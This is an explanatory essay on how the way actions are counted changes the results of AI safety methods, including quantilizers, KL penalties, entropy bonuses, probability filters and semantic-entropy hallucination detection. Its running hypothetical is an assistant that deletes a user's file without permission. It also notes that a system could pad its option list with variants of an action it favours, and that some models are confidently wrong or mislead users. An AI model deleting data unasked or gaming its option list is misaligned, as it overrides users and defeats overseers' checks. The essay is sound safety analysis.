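# How counting actions as the same or different affects AI safety methods based on sampling, novelty and diversity

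## What it means for two actions to be the same

The individuation of actions is the question of when two actions count as the same and when they count as different. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1950s. It also matters in AI safety, because many safety methods work on a list of possible actions. A developer may sample from the list at random, reward a system for trying entries it has not tried before, or report how much of the list a test has covered. Splitting one entry into five can change the results, even though the system's abilities stay the same.

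Suppose an assistant running on a user's computer finds an old file. It can ask the user for permission to remove the file, or it can delete it without asking. There is one way to ask, but there are twenty differently written commands that delete the file. For example, one gives the file's full location, another uses a shortened location, and another includes an extra flag that makes no difference here. All twenty permanently remove the same file. It is defensible to say that the assistant has two options or that it has twenty-one, but the choice affects any calculation that uses the count. If the assistant picks among the options with equal probability, it asks the user half the time when there are two options and about one time in twenty when there are twenty-one.

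Here, an action is anything a system can choose to do or say at one decision point, and an output is an action that consists of text. The twenty commands and the question to the user are all outputs.

### One act or several

The modern argument began with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man who, by moving his arm up and down, works a pump, refills a house's water tank with poisonous water, and poisons the people inside. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, quotes her question: is he performing "four actions? Or only one?" Anscombe answered that there is only one. In those circumstances, moving his arm *is* working the pump, and it is also poisoning the household.

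Donald Davidson held the same view in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. Davidson used the example to argue that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. Wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though he considers these the same event.

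Alvin Goldman took the opposite view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He defined an act-type as a property, such as mowing one's lawn, and an act-token as one agent's having that property at one time. Two act-tokens are the same only if the agent, the property and the time are all the same. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, so a person who turns on a light by flipping a switch performs two acts. The philosopher Irving Thalberg called those who count as Goldman does multipliers and those in the other camp unifiers.

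Much of Goldman's case rests on the word "by". A person lights a room by flipping a switch, but Goldman would not say that the person flips the switch by lighting the room. Identity has no such direction, since if A is B, then B is A. Timing raises a similar problem. If a man shoots someone at noon and the victim dies at midnight, the death comes twelve hours after the shooting, but it sounds false to say that it comes twelve hours after the killing. If the shooting has a property that the killing lacks, they cannot be one event.

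Unifiers have answers to this, though not decisive ones. Pfeifer, who defends their side, doubts that "by" always runs one way. A driver signals a turn by raising his arm, and Pfeifer sees no reason why the driver could not also raise his arm by signalling. As for the timing, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry records the reply that the sentence is merely odd, in the way that "a man married his widow" is odd but true. The same entry lists drawbacks of Goldman's view. Pumping water, pumping it at noon and pumping it while smiling are three properties, so a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs three acts of pumping. Anscombe complained that this was like taking the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* for two men.

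Davidson proposed that events are identical when they have exactly the same causes and effects. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that this test is circular, because causes and effects are themselves events, so applying it requires already knowing which events are the same. Davidson conceded the point. Ordinary judgment does not settle the matter either. In experiments on such cases, Ulatowski's *Act Individuation* found that people distinguish actions differently depending on whether the outcomes are morally good or bad.

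This matters mainly because people count acts for practical purposes, such as sentencing. Pfeifer repeats a case that the philosopher Monroe Beardsley found in a newspaper, about a New Jersey woman who had shot her boyfriend. In addition to her sentence for manslaughter, she received seven years for possessing a deadly weapon and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how possessing the weapon could be two crimes if it was one act.

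The dispute between unifiers and multipliers does little to settle whether the twenty commands are the same action. It concerns how to count something that has happened, such as the man at the pump moving his arm, whereas the twenty commands are alternatives, of which the assistant will issue at most one. If it issues the seventh, a unifier will say that typing the command, deleting the file and freeing some disk space are a single action. It does not follow that typing the eighth would have been the same action as typing the seventh. The eighth would have had slightly different effects, if only a different line in the computer's command history, so by Davidson's own test it would have been a different event. A multiplier will say that typing the seventh and typing the eighth are different properties, while deleting the file is a property that either would bring with it. Both camps can therefore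 agree that the commands differ as commands and are alike as deletions. Whether to count commands or deletions depends on what the count is for.

Davidson's remark about wanting comes closest to this case. He says that someone who wants to turn on the light does not want to do it at one exact moment or in one exact manner, and that any of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy the want equally well. Similarly, someone who wants the file gone has no reason to prefer the seventh command to the eighth.

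### Counting what could happen

Political philosophers have had to count possible actions rather than performed ones in order to compare how much freedom people have. Many think such counting cannot work. Isaiah Berlin wrote that possibilities of action "are not discrete entities like apples". *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (Garnett, 2007) quotes Onora O'Neill's sharper objection that, by listing liberties more specifically, one could always show that "any given set of liberties was as numerous as any other". For example, the freedom to stand for office can be divided into freedoms to stand in particular districts and years, and each further division raises the total.

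A list can also double count. Anyone who hits the bull's eye has also hit the dartboard, so a list that contains both outcomes counts the bull's eye twice. The assistant's list would have the same fault if it included both "delete the file" and the twenty commands, making twenty-two entries in all.

Garnett distinguishes two kinds of freedom, disjunctive and aggregative. Suppose two buses, the 12 and the 88, go to the park. A person is free to go to the park if she may take at least one of them, so a ban on the 12 leaves this disjunctive freedom intact. Her freedom *of* travel to the park is aggregative. It grows with every route she may take, so the ban reduces it. Whether the assistant can delete the file is likewise a disjunctive question, and nineteen extra commands for deleting it don't change the answer. They only increase the number of ways it can delete the file, which is an aggregative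 measure. It is a mistake to compute that number when the question is whether the assistant can delete the file at all.

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, faces a similar problem. Schwarz (2020) points out that an agent's options should be rich enough to tell all the available acts apart, but should contain no information of which the agent is unsure. These requirements conflict. "Delete the file" assumes that the file will be deleted, which the assistant may not be sure of. "Issue the seventh command" assumes less, but describing options at that level gives twenty-one of them again.

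### Classes, partitions and splitting

In mathematics, a relation that behaves like sameness is called an equivalence relation. It holds between everything and itself; if it holds between A and B, it holds between B and A; and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. "Has the same effect on the file as" is an equivalence relation. Goldman's "by" is not, because if someone does A by doing B, they don't also do B by doing A. Resemblance usually fails too, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. A command that deletes the file resembles one that deletes the file and its backup, which resembles one that deletes the folder holding both. A few more steps of this kind lead to a command that wipes the disk, which does not resemble the first command.

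An equivalence relation sorts actions into equivalence classes, or classes, which are sets whose members all count as the same. Together the classes make up a partition, which places every action in exactly one class. Sorting the assistant's actions by their effect on the file gives two classes, one containing the question and the other containing the twenty commands. Sorting them by their exact characters gives twenty-one classes with one member each. If the twenty commands call on four different programs, sorting by program gives five classes, including one for the question. A partition is finer than another if it can be made by splitting the other's classes, and the other is then coarser. Here the partition by characters is finer than the partition by program, which is finer than the partition by effect.

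Exact duplicates differ only in their place on the list, as when the same command appears twice on a menu. Near-duplicates differ in other ways, but none that matter for the purpose at hand. The twenty commands are near-duplicates for someone who cares only about the file, but not for a technician who studies the command history. A further command that moved the file to the trash, where the user could still recover it, would be another near-duplicate for someone who wants a tidy folder but a different action for someone who fears losing work. How to choose the right partition for a purpose is a large subject of its own.

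Splitting means replacing one action with several near-duplicates of it. For example, if a list has two entries, "ask" and "delete", replacing "delete" with the twenty commands that delete the file is a split. The split doesn't change what the assistant can do to the file. Merging is the reverse.

### Where safety methods meet the count

A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what the system did, and reinforcement learning trains the system by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an exact definition of sameness for environments without chance, where the present state and the action together determine the next state. Two actions are redundant if they lead from the present state to the same next state. In the paper's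 smallest example, two of three actions are redundant. A policy that gives all three actions equal probability reaches the shared next state two-thirds of the time. Treating the redundant pair as a single action, and still dividing the probability evenly, reduces this to half.

The definition is exact, but whoever applies it has to choose what to include in the state. Each of the twenty commands leaves a different line in the command history, so no two of them are redundant unless the state excludes the history.

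A language model, such as the one that would run the assistant, produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling from the model. Each of the twenty commands therefore has its own probability, but the procedure doesn't produce a single probability for "delete". To compare texts by meaning, researchers often use embeddings, in which a model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The distances between vectors measure only how similar the texts are, so somebody still has to choose where one class ends and the next begins. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, with people or other models, to find its failures before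 its users do.

Safety methods rely on a count of actions at different points. Sampling methods draw actions from a trusted distribution or penalize a system for departing from one, but a trusted distribution over commands may not give a trusted distribution over what those commands do. Methods that learn what people want from their choices need a list of the options each person turned down, because a choice is informative only in comparison with those options. Novelty methods give a system a bonus for reaching something it has rarely or never reached before, so they need a rule for deciding what counts as the same thing. Diversity measures quantify how varied a set of outputs is, and developers use them to judge and train systems. Coverage is the share of a space of behaviours, harms or faults that a test has reached, and it is hard to judge from a count of attacks because a red team that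 reports two hundred successful attacks may have found two hundred weaknesses or one weakness in two hundred wordings.

Each of these methods can be tested by checking whether its result changes when one action is split and nothing else in the world changes. This test has a precedent in the study of probabilistic reasoning. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* examines how far a conclusion depends on the way a problem is written down. Its main example is the principle of maximum entropy, which spreads probabilities as evenly as the known facts allow. Suppose nothing is known about whether an object is colorful. If "colorful" is the only term, the principle gives it a probability of 1/2. If the term is replaced by "red, blue or green", each of which may be true or false, there are eight combinations. Seven of them include at least one color, so the probability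 of "colorful" rises to 7/8.

In another of their examples, which comes even closer to a split, we know only that half of all birds fly. If the terms are "bird" and "flying bird", there are three possibilities (a bird that flies, a bird that does not, and a non-bird), and the rule gives "bird" a probability of 2/3. Replacing "flying bird" with "flies" also divides the non-birds into those that fly and those that do not. This makes four possibilities, and the probability of "bird" falls to 1/2, even though we have learned nothing new about birds.

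Halpern and Koller proved that a procedure whose results never depend on the description can do little more than draw strict logical consequences from the information it is given. It cannot even treat two unrelated facts as independent by default. They also showed that a procedure can still reach useful conclusions if its results stay the same only under a limited class of redescriptions. For example, the class might include replacing "colorful" with "red, blue or green" but not replacing "red" with "sparrow".

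Splitting is a limited redescription of this sort, so it is fair to test whether it changes a method's result. For the assistant, the test is to run the method when there is only one way to delete the file, run it again when all twenty commands are allowed, and compare the results. A method whose result changes is not always at fault, since the difference between two commands may matter, as it does to the technician with the command history. But a developer who uses the method should know that its result depends on how actions are split.

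## How one answer's probability is divided among its wordings

A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. The probability of any single text is only part of that sum, and this part tends to be smaller when there are more ways to word the answer.

Suppose the assistant with the old file asks the user for permission with probability 0.30, always in the same words, and deletes the file with probability 0.70, spread evenly over the twenty commands. Each command then has a probability of 0.035, so the question is the most likely single output, more than eight times as likely as any one command. A developer who checked only the most probable output would conclude that this assistant asks first, although it deletes the file without asking seven times out of ten.

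### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this effect distorts multiple-choice tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early families of OpenAI models. Such tests commonly counted the listed option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question as the model's answer. But "computer" and "PC" express the same concept and split its probability. If only "PC" is listed, the probability of "computer" is ignored, and an option that expresses a less likely concept may be counted as the model's answer.

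One multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. In another example, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it prefers "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

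Their correction is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It compares an option's probability after the question with its probability in the same kind of context without the question:

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | domain text)

The domain text is a short stub, such as "because" for questions about causes. Suppose a model has to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 a.m." With invented numbers, the first option might have a probability of 0.004 after the full phrase and 0.002 after "because" alone, for a score of 2. The second might have 0.001 and 0.0001, for a score of 10. The second option gets the higher score, even though it is only a quarter as likely after the full phrase, because adding "The bar closed" raises its probability by a larger factor.

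The correction had the best or tied-best accuracy on most of the 16 test sets at every model size, from 62.5% of the sets with the largest GPT-3 model to 87% with a much smaller one. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 33% to 58%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, it scored only 54%, against 77% for a simpler method that averages the log-probability over an option's tokens.

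Accuracy could have improved for reasons other than reduced competition between wordings. To test whether competition had lowered the models' accuracy, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scored one fixed text ("the bar closed") after each option and no wordings competed. In the original form, "it was 3:30AM" had a far lower probability than "it was 3 AM", but in the reversed form "the bar closed" was almost equally probable after either. This is good evidence that wording affects the scores, but the evidence that it lowered accuracy is weaker. If competition had been the main problem, removing it should have helped the plain method, but that method's accuracy rose for only four of the eight model sizes and fell for three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences also read less naturally, which may have hidden a gain.

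Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. For each option they defined a class that contains every text with the same meaning. Ideally one would compare the total probabilities of these classes, but it is rarely possible to list all their members. It is easy, however, to add up the probabilities of the listed options. Whatever is left over is the most that unlisted synonyms could hold. Competition therefore cannot change the prediction if

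1 − (total probability of the listed options) < P(top option) − P(second option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would reach only 0.45. The assistant with the old file fails the condition, because a test that listed the question (0.30) and the seventh command (0.035) would leave 0.665 unlisted, much more than the gap of 0.265. Failing the condition means only that the prediction might change, but in this case it does, because all the unlisted probability belongs to deletion.

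One way to meet the condition is to show the model the answer choices. When Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with lettered choices and one worked example, all six models they tested put nearly all their probability on those choices. Putting more probability on the choices did not always make models more accurate. Two of the models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompt that put the least probability on the choices. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, showing models the choices but not the question raised the probability on the choices from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy rose by only six points, to 30%, when guessing would give 25%.

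They also found that the 2021 correction generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models in their study. The correction is not a substitute for adding up the probabilities of all the wordings in a class, because it divides an option's probability by how common that option is in general. This penalizes an option that is the right answer to many questions.

Different wordings of the same answer can therefore take little probability from each other in a test that shows lettered options and asks for a letter. They can take much more when a model writes freely, as the assistant does, because the probability isn't confined to a short list.

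### Filters that remove improbable texts

The same arithmetic affects any rule that discards improbable texts. If a class has total probability P and n equally likely wordings, each wording has probability P/n. A filter that discards every text with probability below a threshold t therefore discards the whole class if n is greater than P/t. The assistant's total probability of deletion is 0.70, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 keeps the deletion commands if there are fourteen of them but discards them all if there are fifteen. With twenty commands, the filter leaves only the question.

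How much harm this does depends on where the filter is applied. If developers use it to choose which outputs to review, they will never see a deletion, although the assistant deletes the file most of the time. If the filter is part of the assistant, it prevents the deletions, but only by luck. Suppose instead that twenty wordings of the question shared a probability of 0.70 and a single delete command had 0.30. The same filter would remove every wording of the question, and the assistant would always delete the file.

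Adding up the probabilities within each class before applying the threshold avoids the problem, provided that someone can find the wordings. Even a partial list helps, because a meaning is at least as probable as all the different texts found for it combined. Any nine of the delete commands have a combined probability of 0.315, which is enough to show that deletion is more likely than the question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses the same lower bound.

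### Semantic entropy

Summing over wordings also helps to detect when a model is making something up. A model that does not know an answer tends to give different ones when asked repeatedly. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is. It is zero when one item has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more items. But entropy over texts also grows when a model words one answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which is calculated over meanings instead.

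To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers to the same question, usually about ten, and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. The check has to take the question into account, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital. A second model makes these judgements, and its mistakes can put answers in the wrong group. One then adds the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy of the totals.

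Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Frankenstein* and gives one of four answers, each with probability 1/4: "Mary Shelley", "It was Mary Shelley", "Mary Shelley wrote it" and "The author was Mary Shelley". The entropy over texts is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. All four texts have the same meaning, so they form one group with probability 1, and the semantic entropy is zero. If the texts named four different authors instead, both entropies would be about 1.39. The entropy over texts is therefore the same whether the model knows the answer or is guessing among four people.

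In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these three texts is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Researchers judge such measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage with OPT 30B, an openly available model.

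Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method more widely. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over texts, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The comparison with entropy over texts is the most informative here because those two methods differ mainly in whether they merge answers with the same meaning.

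Some companies do not reveal the probabilities of their models' outputs. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues counted answers instead, so that a group with seven of the ten answers got a probability of 0.7, and this worked about as well. They used the counting version on short biographies written by GPT-4, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. They split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. If they had sampled each sentence again instead, the new sentence might have described the person's job when the old one described his family, and the model would have looked uncertain about the facts when it was only uncertain about which to mention first. Their method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true.

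At each step of generating their samples, the software kept at most the fifty most likely tokens and dropped the least likely ones, which together held roughly a tenth of the probability. Grouping the samples cannot recover a meaning that such a filter has removed, although the researchers say that the details of sampling made little difference to their results.

### When all the samples agree

Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. Ten repetitions of the same wrong answer form one group with zero entropy, just as ten repetitions of the right answer do. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address models that are confidently wrong, whether because of faulty training data or because training has led them to mislead users.

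A model's samples often seem to fall into one group even when its answer is wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven question sets. Of the questions a model got wrong, the share with all samples in one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. For GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing on several sets.

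Part of the failure probably comes from how the paper grouped answers. It put them together when the similarity of their embeddings passed a threshold, rather than testing for entailment. The paper also tried von Neumann entropy, which uses the same similarities without a threshold. This raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries, and from 0.50 to 0.77 on a task of reading handwritten cheques. The samples must therefore have differed in ways related to the errors, and the threshold hid those differences. Two answers that disagree only about a sum of money may well have very similar embeddings. But the threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because von Neumann entropy still reached only 0.55 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. The question sets were also small, with at most 200 questions.

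*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a different reason for the failures. Most chat models are trained to follow instructions, and such models may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain. The paper proposes further training to make the answers more varied.

Other researchers look for uncertainty inside each answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) combines the groups with the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, so it requires access to the model's internals. Pawar and colleagues used the token probabilities themselves, which some companies provide. When all the samples fell into one group, wrong answers typically showed more uncertainty about individual tokens than right ones on six of the seven sets. Still, depending on the set, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in these cases showed less token uncertainty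 than the median right answer. A classifier they trained on both kinds of evidence did best in nearly half of their comparisons, and no method did best in all of them.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) raises the separate objection that small changes to the model can considerably change the probabilities of texts. An entropy computed from those probabilities is therefore less reliable than it looks when reported as a single number.

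### Meanings that a small sample misses

If a class has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. With ten samples, a class with probability 0.10 has a 35% chance of never appearing, and one with probability 0.05 has a 60% chance. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer one. Entropy computed from ten samples tends to be too low because the calculation leaves out the classes that did not appear.

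Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. A standard tool is the Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), the idea came largely from Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code. It estimates the sample's coverage, which here means the total probability of all the classes seen so far:

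coverage ≈ 1 − f1/n

Here n is the number of samples and f1 is the number of classes that appear exactly once. If a sample's class appears only once, that class would be new to someone who had seen all the other samples. So f1/n is the share of samples that would have been new given the rest, and it estimates the chance that the next sample will belong to a new class.

Suppose ten answers to a question about Canada's capital include six for Ottawa, two for Toronto, one for Montreal and one for Vancouver. Two cities appear only once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, and the next answer has about a 20% chance of naming a city not yet seen. This estimate depends on first grouping the answers by city. If all ten are worded differently and left ungrouped, each counts as a class that appears once, and the estimated coverage is zero. A tester would then believe that the sample had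 missed nearly all the likely answers, when it probably already included the most common ones.

Dividing the number of observed classes, k, by the estimated coverage gives an estimate of how many classes there are in total:

number of classes ≈ kn / (n − f1)

In the example, this is 4 × 10 / 8, or five cities. If no class appears exactly once, the formula returns k. If every sample is in a class of its own, f1 equals n and the formula divides by zero, so it gives no estimate.

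The formula is also less reliable than it looks, because it treats a share of the probability as a share of the classes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the fraction of classes observed. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) defines it as the observed classes' share of the probability, which is what the Good-Turing estimator estimates. The two are equal only if the unseen classes are on average as common as the seen ones, and the unseen ones are usually rarer. For example, if one answer has a probability of 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, all ten samples will give the common answer about 39% of the time. The formula then returns one class when there are ten, so the estimate would not reveal a dangerous answer among the nine rare ones.

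McCabe and colleagues use the term "semantic alphabet size" for the number of different meanings a model can produce in response to a prompt. They estimate it by taking the larger of the Good-Turing count and a second count, which is based on how strongly each pair of answers entail each other and doesn't require sorting the answers into separate groups. When every sample has a different meaning, they use only the second count. They then used this estimate to correct semantic entropy for meanings missing from the samples. They measured error against the entropy computed from 100 samples and the model's own probabilities, which stood in for the true value. With ten samples, the corrected entropy had a smaller error than the usual version for all twenty combinations of model and question set. For one model on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

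The 2025 study also found that two ways of counting distinct meanings, the hybrid count and the pairwise count, identified wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. Kuhn and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when OPT 30B gave an average of 3.9 different meanings in ten answers to trivia questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. But a large number of meanings is not always a sign of error. One of the study's question sets includes a question with 722 acceptable kinds of answer, so a model could give a different one each time and always be right. The study used only models with at most 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

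Using some correction seems to matter more than which one is used. McCabe and Huang tested several entropy estimators from statistics and ecology on five models and six question sets. Most of the estimators detected wrong answers better than standard semantic entropy did, but the AUROCs of five of the better ones differed by less than 0.001. The pairwise count of meanings again performed best.

Other methods try to get more from each sample. Ciosek and colleagues start with a rough estimate of how many meanings a question's answers are likely to have. They update it using the answers they see and the minimum probability those answers imply for each meaning, and draw more samples for questions whose entropy is still unclear. This matched the 2024 method's detection quality with 59% as many samples. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) steers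 the model toward answers with different meanings, so fewer samples repeat the same meaning in different words.

Corrections based on the observed classes have little effect when all the samples fall into one class. The Good-Turing coverage and the estimated number of classes are then both 1, and McCabe and Huang note that their own estimator gives the same result as the uncorrected one in this case. Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with two versions of semantic entropy that correct for missing classes, and neither differed from the standard version by more than 0.03 in AUROC on any question set.

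## Which sampling rules are affected by duplicates

A sampling rule picks an action at random according to a set of probabilities. Suppose a developer splits one action into twenty near-duplicates. Many sampling rules give the same result as before if the duplicates divide the original's probability among them. But if each duplicate gets its own new share, a rare action can become the most likely one.

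### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of picking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If it always takes the action with the highest expected winnings, it has no reason to avoid crashing the market. People rarely do things that crash markets, so a system that stays close to what people do is less likely to crash one.

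The procedure starts from a reference distribution ρ, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, a prediction of how well each would serve the goal. It then keeps the best actions until their combined probability under ρ reaches q, and draws one of them in proportion to its probability under ρ. With q = 1, the procedure imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the best action.

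The kept actions had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q:

probability of action a ≤ ρ(a) / q

If costs are never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under ρ) / q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the reference distribution, and this limit holds even if nobody knows how harmful each action is. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on each action's probability achieves higher expected utility, as *when to use quantilization* recounts.

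Suppose the reference distribution gives equal probability to 100 actions. One is harmful and has a cost of 1, and the others have a cost of 0. The expected cost under the reference distribution is 0.01, so with q = 0.1 the bound is 0.10. If someone adds nine copies of the harmful action and again gives every entry equal probability, ten of the 109 entries are harmful. The expected cost rises to 10/109, or about 0.092, and the bound rises to about 0.92. If the harmful action has the highest expected utility, the quantilizer reaches these bounds, so it does harm 10% of the time without the copies and about 92% of the time with them. Taylor's theorem holds in both cases, but in the second the bound is relative to a reference distribution whose expected cost is about nine times as high.

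If the ten copies instead share the original's probability of 0.01, evenly or not, the bound stays at 0.10. The quantilizer's behaviour doesn't change either, provided that the copies all have the same expected utility and it handles ties correctly. Ties matter because the cut-off can fall among several equally good actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper on how a decision-maker's options shape its choices, resolves such ties in proportion to reference probability, which gives a class the same total before and after a split. Dividing the remaining probability equally among the tied actions would favour whichever class had more copies.

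The same paper proves a theorem about quantilizers with a uniform reference distribution. The theorem applies when a larger set of outcomes contains several copies of a smaller one, meaning that swapping outcomes turns the smaller set into different parts of the larger. For most utility functions, the quantilizer is then at least as likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller. These copies are different outcomes, not near-duplicates, but a uniform distribution gives both the same probability.

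MIRI acknowledged that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of reference distribution. A distribution based on what people do has an advantage, because people delete files without asking at some overall rate, no matter how many commands could do it. A uniform distribution over a list lacks this advantage, since each additional command that deletes files makes deletion more likely to be sampled. It is especially risky if the system helps write the list, because it could add thousands of trivial variations on an action it rates highly.

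A developer can also create a uniform list by accident when removing repeated samples to tidy the data. Suppose a trusted model asks the user for permission with probability 0.98, always in the same words, and deletes the file with probability 0.02, spread evenly over the twenty commands. The developer draws 10,000 samples to approximate the reference distribution and gets about 9,800 copies of the question and about ten of each command. If deletion has the higher expected utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 deletes the file 20% of the time. But if the developer removes the repeats first, twenty of the twenty-one remaining entries are delete commands, and the quantilizer always deletes the file. Merging repeated samples is safe only if the merged entry keeps their combined count.

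The bound also depends on what counts as one decision. If a task has two steps and the system quantilizes each separately with q = 0.1, each step can become up to 10 times more probable, so a pair of steps can become up to 100 times more probable. Quantilizing over whole pairs limits the increase to a factor of 10. For a language model that writes hundreds of tokens, quantilizing each token separately would make the bound on the whole text useless.

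### Reference penalties and entropy bonuses

Developers more often restrain a system by adjusting its reward during training. A reference penalty subtracts an amount that grows as the policy π departs from ρ. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / ρ(a)]

This is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the policy often takes actions that are rare under ρ. If β sets the strength of the penalty and r(a) is the reward for action a, the best policy for a single choice is

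π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(r(a)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose k near-duplicates have equal rewards and share the original's reference probability. Their weights are ρ₁ exp(r/β), ρ₂ exp(r/β) and so on, which add up to the original's weight, ρ exp(r/β). The split cancels out.

An entropy bonus instead adds α times the entropy of the policy to the reward, which encourages the system to keep trying different actions. The best policy for a single choice is then

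π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/α)

The same formula appears as the Boltzmann model of human choice. It contains no reference probability for the copies to share, so each copy gets the full weight of the original. The total weight of k copies is

k exp(r/α) = exp((r + α ln k)/α)

Having k copies is therefore equivalent to having an extra reward of α ln k.

Suppose the assistant's reward for deleting the file is 1 lower than its reward for asking, and α = 0.5. With one delete command, the assistant deletes the file 12% of the time. With twenty, the extra reward is 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5. This is larger than the difference of 1, so the assistant deletes the file 73% of the time.

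An entropy bonus is a reference penalty with a uniform reference distribution, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over n actions equals ln n minus the entropy. Designers can therefore often replace the bonus with a penalty whose reference distribution they choose. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) did this for a system that designs training levels for other AI systems. The system fills each cell of a grid with a wall, an empty space, a goal, a key or a door. An entropy bonus would push it toward using all five equally often, although a level can have at most one goal, one key and one door. The paper's reference distribution gives those three objects a 1% probability each and divides the rest between walls and empty spaces.

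In tasks with several steps, the number of actions in one state also affects which actions the system chooses in earlier states. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, give an example in which an agent can finish directly or pass through a second state that offers n ways to finish. All routes earn the same reward. With an entropy bonus, the agent finishes directly with probability 1/(n + 1), so if the second state offers twenty equivalent ways to finish, the agent finishes directly less than 5% of the time.

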